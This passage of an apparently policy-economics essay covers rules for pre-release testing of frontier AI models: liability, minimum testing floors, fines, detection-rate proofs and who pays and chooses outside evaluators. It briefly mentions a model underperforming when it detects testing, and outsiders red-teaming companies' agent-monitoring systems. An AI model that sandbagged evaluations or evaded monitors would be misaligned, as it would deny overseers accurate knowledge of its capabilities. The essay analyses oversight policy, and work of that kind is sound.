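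The obvious remedy is strict liability without a limit, which charges the developer afterwards for the harm it did to everyone else. The developer then gains u − (N + 1) × D from each user, the same as society does, so it makes the right choice.

This works only if the developer and society expect the same harm. A developer that expects less harm also expects to pay less, and one that is sure its system is harmless will release it whatever the charge, because it doesn't expect to pay.

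The teaching model gives a similar result. A developer that was certain to pay for the full $100 billion of harm would test for 7.78 weeks if it agreed that its AI model had a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it thought the chance was 0.5%, it would test for only 3.18 weeks.

A regulator could instead charge developers in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this can work too, but only if the regulator adjusts the charge for what the developer believes. The regulator can't observe those beliefs, and a developer would pay less if it exaggerated how worried it was.

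A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring a test and then deciding on release. It either allows a full release immediately or limits the developer to a test of a certain size. After a test, it uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or order its withdrawal. In the model, this gives the best possible outcome even if the regulator doesn't learn what the developer thinks and the law caps damages at the developer's sales revenue.

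"Best possible" here means best according to society's beliefs, which the regulator is assumed to share. If the developer was right to be relaxed, the rule would force it to act on the regulator's mistake. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that a tax could produce the same result if it confiscated the developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the plan, which is much the same as a rule backed by a large enough fine.

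### A test that exposes the public

This result does not prove that the law should make developers test more. The test in the model is a limited release to real users, and each extra user adds to the harm that everyone else suffers. The best test for society is therefore smaller than the one the developer would choose, and the regulator's rule caps the number of test users.

A week of laboratory elicitation, by contrast, exposes nobody unless something escapes, and its main drawback is delay. The developer in the illustration wants less of it than society does. The theory therefore supports giving a regulator a say over both the test and the release, but it doesn't show that a minimum number of weeks is the best rule.

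The 2025 version blurs this distinction by using "beta testing" for both limited releases and red-teaming, in which hired experts look for weaknesses. The May 2026 version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles 2026), confines the analysis to beta testing. Its example is Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, which fits the mathematics much better than a laboratory test would.

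The earliest drafts of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) are closer to laboratory testing than the later ones. The December 2023 draft assumes that a test on a vanishingly small group reveals everything, so the only real cost of testing is the sales lost while the test runs. Under this assumption, the developer tests too rarely. When the uncertainty is moderate, it releases the system immediately, even though testing first would be better for society.

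That draft also reached nearly the opposite conclusion about policy. Neither approval nor required testing was enough, because the developer also chose how novel to make its system. A developer that needed approval only for the finished product still built something too risky. Required testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap, even if damages couldn't exceed revenue.

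Guerreiro and colleagues kept that conclusion in a January 2024 revision and had added disagreement about the risks by September. In the 2025 version, the developer starts with a finished system and no longer chooses how novel it is, which removes the main reason for adding liability. Real developers do choose what to train, so the older advice to combine a required test with liability seems the better guide for them.

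### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce the risks.

Companies that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice (2025) accept that they will often have to meet at least the state of the art, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by simpler means. The Code's appendix on elicitation is the nearest thing to an effort floor in current law. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that keeps low the risks that testers draw out too little and that the model deceives them. The elicitation must match both what people who might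 misuse the model could do and how the model is likely to be used. Examples include fine-tuning, agent software, tools and changes to how much computing the model can use on each problem.

The Code also covers who does the testing and what resources they have. A template that METR (2025) wrote for company safety frameworks has sections on qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources, though "adequate" is open to interpretation.

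Signing the Code of Practice is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act, and that the Commission's power to demand information, get access to models or recall them began on August 2, 2026. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that signatories must report a model's risks to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. They don't have to wait for the office to approve the model, though, so this isn't the two-stage system that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend.

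California and New York mainly require developers to publish a policy and follow it. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law sets a minimum amount of elicitation.

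A developer that must follow its own published policy can still promise only 1.35 weeks of testing. If it promised 9.56 weeks in California and then stopped after 1.35, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, which is less than the illustrative developer loses from a few hours of delay. The policy could still hurt the developer in a lawsuit after an accident, and it lets outsiders see how little testing the developer has promised.

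### Which minimum?

A week of testing can be very good or nearly useless. The table shows what happens if the illustrative developer tests for the full 9.56 weeks but searches less well.

| Quality of the search (illustrative) | Dangers missed | Total social loss |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed so far | 0.84% | $243 million |
| Half as good | 9.2% | $659 million |
| A quarter as good | 30% | $1,714 million |
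| A tenth as good | 62% | $3,301 million |

If the testing were about a seventh as good as assumed, the developer would miss 51% of dangers, the same share as with its original 1.35 weeks of testing, so society would gain nothing from the eight extra weeks of delay.

A developer might test badly because it doesn't know how to do better, or because finding a dangerous capability would commit it to expensive safeguards. Requiring a minimum number of weeks of testing addresses neither cause. It also doesn't reward the developer for finding better methods, because the required number of weeks stays the same.

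A minimum budget would be even easier to satisfy with bad testing. AISI paid $10 an attempt for its hacking tasks. At that price, the $9.56 million testing budget in society's best plan would buy more than 950,000 attempts, most of which could repeat an approach that had already failed. To avoid delay, the developer would also try to spend the whole budget in a few days. But more money doesn't always make the search faster, because people still need time to read transcripts and repair faulty tests.

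The Code's standard, that testing should match the people who might misuse the model, makes the right comparison, because a missed capability does harm only if someone else manages to draw it out. But it is hard to decide whom to match. A student and a foreign intelligence service have very different budgets, and a company can choose to match the smaller one. Since computing keeps getting cheaper, a test that matches today's attackers may also not match next year's.

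#### Proving that the test works

A fourth kind of legal minimum would require the developer to show that its tests find a capability when it is there. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) explains that testers would need to run their procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and record how often they find it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate, and that without it nobody can judge how much evidence a negative result provides.

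The rate of false alarms matters too. Let d₁ be the chance that a testing campaign produces the harmful behaviour in a dangerous model, and d₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns that find nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

[(1 − d₁) ÷ (1 − d₀)]ⁿ

In Kaur's illustrative case, d₁ is 90% and d₀ is 10%, so one clean campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. If d₀ is instead 85%, a clean campaign divides the odds by only 1.5, and five of them together lower the odds less than one does when d₀ is 10%. A high success rate on dangerous models does little to make testing informative if the testers get the same result from nearly every model.

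A minimum number of test questions is a weak requirement for a similar reason. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 questions has a 59% chance of giving none on a 520-question test. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 100 questions, that chance falls to 0.5%. A benchmark that provides good evidence about common failures can therefore be almost worthless for detecting rare ones.

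In the illustrative example, the law could require testers to miss no more than 0.84% of dangers, without specifying how long testing should take. A developer whose methods worked twice as fast would meet that standard in 4.78 weeks and save about $244 million, nearly all of it from the shorter delay. This kind of minimum gives companies a large financial incentive to invent better tests.

Such a low miss rate is hard to prove, though. For 95% confidence, testers would need about 355 reference trials in a row without a miss, compared with 29 to show that they miss no more than 10%. A hundred questions from one expert count as a single trial if each is based on the last answer. Two independent campaigns that each miss 10% would together miss only 1%, but Kaur says independence means starting again with different people or different random choices and no shared results.

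The capability may also be easier to find in the reference model than in the new one. If the new model underperforms when it detects that it is being tested, the rate measured on the reference model will overstate the chance of finding the capability in the new model. Testers could also become good at finding the capability in the reference model but remain poor at finding it in others. For biological weapons, building a reference model might itself be dangerous. Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and it uses invented detection rates for campaigns to show how the formula works.

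A proven detection rate still seems the best legal minimum for hacking, where testers can check success automatically and many models already have the skill. For other dangers, the Code's approach may be the most a regulator can require at present, perhaps with a minimum number of weeks of testing to prevent the most rushed releases.

### How often would the regulator have to catch a cheat?

Meeting a legal minimum of 9.56 weeks of testing would cost the illustrative developer $489 million, including its own expected damages. Stopping at 1.35 weeks would cost it $171 million, so ignoring the minimum saves it $318 million.

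The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an illustrative turnover of $70 billion, the maximum is $2.1 billion. A risk-neutral developer facing that maximum will comply if the expected fine is more than $318 million, which requires about a 15% chance of being fined.

Catching 15% of offenders seems easy when the offence is stopping after nine days, because a regulator can compare the date when training ended with the date of release. A minimum standard for the quality of testing would reveal more about danger, but it would be harder to enforce, because the regulator would have to read the transcripts and judge whether better testers would have tried something else. It might well catch fewer than 15% of developers that test for the full period but do it badly.

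If the chance of a fine were only 5%, the developer would ignore a floor of 9.56 weeks and go back to testing for 1.35 weeks. But it would meet any floor up to 5.1 weeks, because complying would cost less than breaking the rule. A floor of 5.1 weeks would cut the total social loss to about $498 million. A regulator that can't catch many offenders should therefore require less testing, as a court should when a developer has few assets.

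Turnover also matters. A developer with the same costs but turnover below about $10.6 billion would rather pay the maximum fine than meet the 9.56-week floor, even if it were certain to be caught. A start-up usually loses less from a week's delay, so meeting the floor costs it less. But a young company in a close race could have low sales and still lose a lot from a delay.

Refusing permission to release is a much stronger threat than a fine. At $50 million a week, six months off the market would cost the illustrative developer about $1.3 billion, and it could not avoid that loss by escaping detection. A release condition also shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer, which has to convince the regulator that it has tested properly. However, a slow regulator could hold up harmless models, and society would lose $20 million for each week of delay.

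### After a danger is found

Requiring a minimum amount of testing doesn't prevent harm by itself. If a fix costs $5 billion, the illustrative developer will still release a dangerous model unless its test records would count heavily against it in court. A developer that does this obeys the law and finds 99% of dangers but fixes none of them. The total social loss is then $5.2 billion, slightly more than if it hadn't tested at all.

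If the law also made the developer fix the danger before release, the loss would fall to about $491 million. That figure includes the expected cost of the fix, assuming the fix also costs society $5 billion. Nearly all the benefit of the legal minimum comes from requiring the fix.

The EU's requirement that companies reduce systemic risks is a rule of this kind, though a company and a regulator may disagree about whether a risk is low enough. The approval step in the two-stage model of Guerreiro and colleagues serves the same purpose more directly. A duty to publish test results lets the developer decide whether to fix a problem, and it may still judge that bad publicity would cost less than the fix.

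The rule also has to cover unclear results. If only a definite finding of danger triggers safeguards, a developer that doesn't want them has a reason to run inconclusive tests. The precautionary rule described earlier, which requires safeguards until testing has ruled out the danger, would remove that reason.

### When a floor and liability work better together

A single legal minimum can't suit every model. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) studies this problem for accidents in general. Each party knows how much harm it might do, but the regulator knows only how potential harm is distributed across all parties. The regulator therefore sets one standard, x*(average harm), the level of care that would be right for a party that might do average harm. This makes the safer parties take too much care and the more dangerous ones too little.

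Under liability, by contrast, people take more care when they might do more harm, but still too little. When both rules apply, each party takes the care the standard requires or the care liability would lead it to choose, whichever is higher. Shavell finds that the best standard is then usually lower than it would be without liability, because the regulator can leave the dangerous cases to liability and aim the standard at the rest.

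In his numerical example, the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Without liability, the best standard requires injurers to spend $86.12 on care. If injurers have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70, and most of them choose to spend more than that. If they have $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard is $86.12 again, because liability doesn't lead anyone to spend more than the standard requires.

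The illustrative AI developer is a more extreme case of this last group. Liability alone would make it test for 1.35 weeks, so a legal minimum of 9.56 weeks would determine how long it tests. The result is different for a developer that could pay for any harm it caused and would certainly have to. Suppose half of all models would do $10 billion of harm if dangerous and the other half $190 billion, and only the developer knows which kind it has.

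| Rule (illustrative) | Testing for a $10 billion danger (weeks) | Testing for a $190 billion danger (weeks) | Average social loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 9.56 weeks, no liability | 9.56 | 9.56 | $243 million |
| Liability, no floor | 3.18 | 9.07 | $231 million |
| Liability and a floor of 4.95 weeks | 4.95 | 9.07 | $219 million |
| Floor of 4.95 weeks that protects from liability | 4.95 | 4.95 | $524 million |

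The third rule is the best of the four because the floor counteracts the developer's incentive to avoid delay in the less dangerous case, while liability keeps the developer testing in the more dangerous one.

In the last row, complying with the legal minimum protects the company from lawsuits, so it tests no more than the minimum requires. Shavell notes that meeting a regulation doesn't generally protect anyone from liability, and he considers this sensible for much the same reason. AI companies will probably ask for such protection in return for accepting a minimum. In the example, granting it would more than double the loss.

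### When the regulator doesn't know enough

Regulators can't know the right number of weeks, because nobody knows q, k or H. But in the illustrative example, setting the floor too low costs more than setting it too high by about the same amount. A floor of 5 weeks, about four and a half below the best, gives a total social loss of $515 million, compared with $299 million for a floor of 14 weeks, about as far above it. A regulator that is unsure how fast testing works should therefore err towards requiring too much testing.

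This advice is wrong if most of the models it covers are harmless. For a model with a one-in-2,000 chance of being dangerous, the best amount of testing for society is about two and a half days, and a floor of 9.56 weeks would waste around $152 million. A floor therefore needs a sensible limit on which models it covers. EU law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They worried that the threshold, which applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon fail to identify the right ones.

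Developers usually know their own models better than a regulator does, but not in every respect. Shavell extends his model to include a regulator that knows something about the risk that the parties don't. If the parties underestimate the danger, liability works badly, because they respond to the damages they expect, and a standard can correct the mistake. A government body that has tested models from several companies might know which methods tend to reveal hidden abilities, or that attackers have started to use a new method. An honest developer that has seen only its own tests could be too optimistic.

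A legal minimum can also become the most that developers do, even if the law doesn't protect those who meet it from lawsuits. Courts may treat meeting the minimum as proof of reasonable care, and managers may find it hard to justify a ninth week of testing if the law requires eight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code as a minimum standard that might shape what is expected of developers around the world. If many countries copied the Code, they would also copy any weakness in how it defines good testing.

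The Code tries to avoid this by tying the floor to the state of the art, which rises as methods improve. But a company that invents a more thorough but slower test may raise the standard for itself as well as its rivals, so it has a reason to keep the test secret or not develop it. (A company far ahead of its rivals might welcome a standard they would struggle to meet.) A required detection rate wouldn't discourage faster methods in the same way, since the company could use them to finish sooner. However, somebody would have to build new reference models as dangerous capabilities changed.

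## Does it matter who pays for evaluation and who carries it out?

A developer that tests its own model pays for the tests, carries them out, decides when to stop, and decides what to do about the results. An outsider can take over some of these roles and leave the rest. For example, a government could pay for the developer's tests and ask for nothing else, or a nonprofit could test the model for free and have no say in its release.

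### Paying the bill and setting the effort

In the illustrative example, if someone else pays the developer's testing bill of $1 million a week, the developer's optimal testing time increases by only 0.04 weeks, or about seven hours, because nearly all of the weekly cost of testing comes from delay.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Weeks of testing | Chance of missing the danger, if present | Total social loss |
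|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays, tests and decides | 1.35 | 51% | $2,578 million |
| Public pays the developer's testing bill | 1.39 | 50% | $2,529 million |
| Public pays for a second team that works alongside the developer's | 1.37 | 26% | $1,305 million |
| An outsider decides when testing stops | 9.56 | 0.84% | $243 million |

Public money does far more good if it buys extra testing. A second team as good as the developer's, searching independently at the same time, would halve the chance of missing a dangerous capability for about $1.4 million and would hardly change the release date.

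The gain is largest when an outsider decides when testing stops. The outsider doesn't have to pay for the tests or run them, because the developer's own staff could keep testing until the outsider was satisfied. But the outsider must see the transcripts, and the developer must fix the problems found. Outsiders who ran the tests themselves with poor access, and so worked half as fast, would do best to test for 16.35 weeks, with a total social loss of $427 million.

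An outsider might also be too cautious, since someone else pays for the delay. An outsider that counted only the harm and the $1 million a week would test for 15.6 weeks, and the total social loss would be $331 million. That is still far better than leaving the decision to the developer, though such caution would be wasteful for a model that was almost certainly harmless.

A government could instead pay the developer to test for the extra weeks. To make 9.56 weeks the developer's own best choice, it would have to pay about $50 million for each week of testing, or $480 million per model. Nineteen times out of twenty, the money would go to the developer of a harmless model. Paying by the week would also reward developers for testing slowly.

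### Better tests as a public good

A published elicitation method is close to a public good, which is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to keep from those who haven't paid. Suppose a developer could invent a method that doubled the speed of testing. In the illustrative example, the method would save the developer about $50 million on one model. If five such developers each used it on one model, society would save about $6.4 billion. Yet a developer that considered only its own costs would turn the research down if it cost $60 million.

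Findings can help other developers too. If news of a dangerous capability in one model raised a rival's estimate of the danger in its own from 5% to 50%, the rival would test for 5.95 weeks instead of 1.35. The developer that made the discovery has little reason to count this benefit. (It would gain sales if its rivals delayed, but only if its own customers didn't take fright first.)

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes a broader case for public support, recommending that governments treat the tools and reliable data needed to check AI's work as public goods. In its model, the cost of automating work falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of checking that work falls much less because checking takes human time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Where automation is cheap and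 checking is too expensive, companies gain by using unchecked AI, since they keep the profits and share the risk with everyone else.

This argument assumes that AI can't take over the checking. The paper's reason is that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, which would give people false confidence. For elicitation, the assumption is only partly right. Software can check whether a model has retrieved a hidden string from a practice computer, but METR needed people to discover that its scoring code was rejecting correct answers. The paper's model also deals mainly with checking the work of deployed AI agents, so it supports public funding for elicitation only by analogy.

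The paper's advice to companies conflicts with its advice to governments. It says the ability to verify AI's work may become a company's most defensible advantage over rivals. A company that acted on this would keep its best tests to itself, which strengthens the case for paying someone else to develop tests that everyone can use.

Publishing everything would be a mistake, though, because models may learn the answers to published test questions in training, and attackers could also use a good method for drawing out a dangerous ability. A public body could share such material only with developers and trusted testers. This would keep most of the benefit of publishing, since few developers make the most capable models.

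### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a tester comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 industrial plants. State rules required each plant to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its pollution. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, which was less than a proper set of measurements cost, so some auditors were evidently skipping some of them.

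The researchers left about half the plants under the old system. For the others, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
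- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were often false. For one air pollutant, they reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they looked compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

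The changes cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors taking the new jobs can't explain the drop. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. The regulator already punished the worst offenders, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

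Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They expect the changes to depend on each other. For example, random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the work, nor would higher pay if nobody checked the results. They also found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

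#### What carries over to AI?

AI testing can create incentives similar to those in Gujarat. A tester that relies on a developer for its next job has a reason to be lenient, and a low fixed fee encourages it to run a few automatic tests and stop. Paying testers centrally and having someone other than the developer assign them would weaken both incentives. The experiment also supports the earlier point about remediation, since honest reports reduced pollution where the regulator could act on them.

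Repeat testing is much harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and get a roughly accurate reading. A second AI team can reveal a danger that the first missed, but if it finds nothing, both teams may have missed one.

Missed dangers are also rarer than false pollution readings. Suppose a lazy tester stops after 1.35 weeks on every model, and a second team repeats each test with the same effort. On the illustrative figures, only about one repeat test in 80 would find a danger the first tester missed. With a few dozen important releases a year, the lazy tester could keep its reputation for a long time.

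The reference models described by Kaur offer a way around this problem. If someone included a model with a known dangerous capability among the ordinary ones, without telling the testers, it would soon become clear how often they detect such capabilities. A central fund could then pay them for accuracy, as in Gujarat. But Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, whereas AI has only a handful of evaluators with the necessary skills, and each developer would soon know them all.

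### Who pays and who decides in 2026

#### Public institutes

AISI is the best-funded public tester. Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026, the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Funding doesn't guarantee AISI access to models before release, because that access depends on voluntary agreements. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports emerged in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. AISI wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. By October, AISI was testing the latest generation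 of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the minister responsible acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology can't count on permanent access.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November Associated Press story in La Nación. At the illustrative $1 million a week, that would pay for about ten weeks of testing on one model.

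CAISSI also had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the government could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a plan to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but hadn't released it, so outsiders couldn't judge how much testing it called for. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that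 in June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the agency in law and authorise its funding.

#### Nonprofits and embedded evaluators

METR relies mainly on donations, including from AISI. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies it studies. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so lack of money is no longer an obvious reason for it to be lenient with anyone.

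In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the most generous arrangement so far. Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use internal systems much as its own risk assessment teams do. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these without revealing the redacted material.

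Other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also planned an intermediate level, in which evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval.

Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may well do honest work, but like the auditors in Gujarat, it could lose a customer by reporting unwelcome results.

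#### The White House accord and two California bills

On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have an independent external auditor or evaluator check whether its safety controls work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An independent board committee at each company receives the reports and makes sure any problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

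Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common, government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. An auditor could find that a company's controls work as intended even if those controls call for only 1.35 weeks of elicitation.

Two California bills would give the state more say over who checks AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. If developers could choose their certifier, they would have a reason to look for a lenient one. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state. Registration could keep out the worst auditors, but neither bill as introduced would let a certifier or auditor stop a release.

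| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who sets the effort | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | British taxpayers | AISI and the developer, by agreement | AISI, within the access it gets | Developer |
| CAISSI's tests | US taxpayers | CAISSI and the developer, by agreement | Unclear, as the framework is unpublished | Developer |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR, within the access it gets | Anthropic |
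| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not yet settled | Anthropic |
| Auditors under the accord | Probably the company | The company | The company and its auditor | The company |

The last column barely changes because none of the testers in the table can block a release, although governments can put informal pressure on a company and the European Commission can recall a model. Testers can have a right to publish, which gives them some influence. In the earlier example of a $5 billion fix, the developer would repair a dangerous model only if a record of the danger could count against the developer in court, and a published finding would be such a record.

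### When the developer can say no

The right to publish also gives a developer a reason to keep outsiders away. In that example, a free and perfect outside test would cost the developer $50 million on average (5% × $1 billion). It would agree to the test only if refusing cost it more than that, perhaps through bad publicity or the loss of cautious customers. Voluntary access therefore works best with developers that expect a good report.

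Car safety testers have easier access to the products they test than AI evaluators do. US government researchers crash cars, publish the results and set national standards, and they can buy the cars from any dealer. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test an AI model before its release. Once the model is on sale, they can test it without permission, but by then attackers can use it too.

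Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, since an evaluator's computer is one more place from which someone could steal a model or its secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either. On the illustrative figures, though, a second testing team reduces the total social loss by about $1.3 billion. If a stolen dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm, the team's access would have to create a one-in-four chance of theft to cancel that benefit. The developer weighs the risk of theft differently, because a thief could sell its secrets to a rival even if the model was harmless.

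Technology may reduce the risk. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes audits that use a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that lets auditors examine agreed material without the company handing over everything else. AVERI, which audited Google DeepMind, presents this as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. An enclave could help an auditor check records of past tests, but it may help less with elicitation, which is more open-ended, because testers often don't know what access they need until something odd happens.

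#### Dependence without a salary

A tester can come to serve the organisation it is meant to check even if it takes no fee. AVERI took no compensation for the DeepMind audit and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but it accepts free use of several companies' models. Such access may matter more to a research group than money, because without it the group has nothing to study. A publicly funded tester depends instead on a government, which may want its own country's companies to win.

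AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding to pay for audits on a larger scale. The sums are small for the industry. At the illustrative $1 million a week, 9.56 weeks of testing for five models would cost about $48 million, slightly less than one developer loses from a week's delay. But if the companies that paid into the pool also chose the testers, they would be copying only the pooled funding from the Gujarat reform. An outside body would have to assign the testers and protect them from dismissal over an unwelcome result.

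#### Are there enough testers?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a company like Anthropic. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people with access to everything may spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents.

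Small teams can still find a lot. In March 2026, METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises tested monitoring, not dangerous capabilities, but they suggest that a few skilled outsiders are worth having even if they can't examine everything.

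The shortage could get worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that people become expert checkers by first doing routine work, much of which companies are automating. If this is right, a public institute could provide training for testers that a company in a hurry has little reason to pay for. But the institute would lose many of the testers it trained to developers, which can offer higher salaries.

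### Would developers leave the testing to others?

A developer that knows someone else will test its model has less reason to test the model itself. In the illustrative example, the developer cuts its own testing from 1.35 weeks to 0.35 when it knows outsiders will spend a week on the model afterwards. Total testing is still 1.35 weeks.

A second team working at the same time as the developer's own team halves the chance of missing a danger, whereas a week of outside testing at the end may achieve nothing. This is because the developer wouldn't stop its own team's testing to save $1 million a week in salaries, since finding dangers is worth far more to it than that.

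A compulsory period for outside testing could make the developer test more. Suppose the law gives outsiders four weeks with the finished model before its release. Since the developer has to wait anyway, another week of its own testing costs it only $1 million, so it also tests for the full four weeks. Together, the two teams miss 1.8% of dangers, and the total social loss falls to about $180 million. This is less than the $243 million for the best plan with a single team, because two teams can search as much in four weeks as one team in eight.

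That figure depends on the teams finding different things. If the outsiders use the developer's tests and agent software, they may spend four weeks confirming what the developer already knows. They should start with their own methods and look at the developer's results later.
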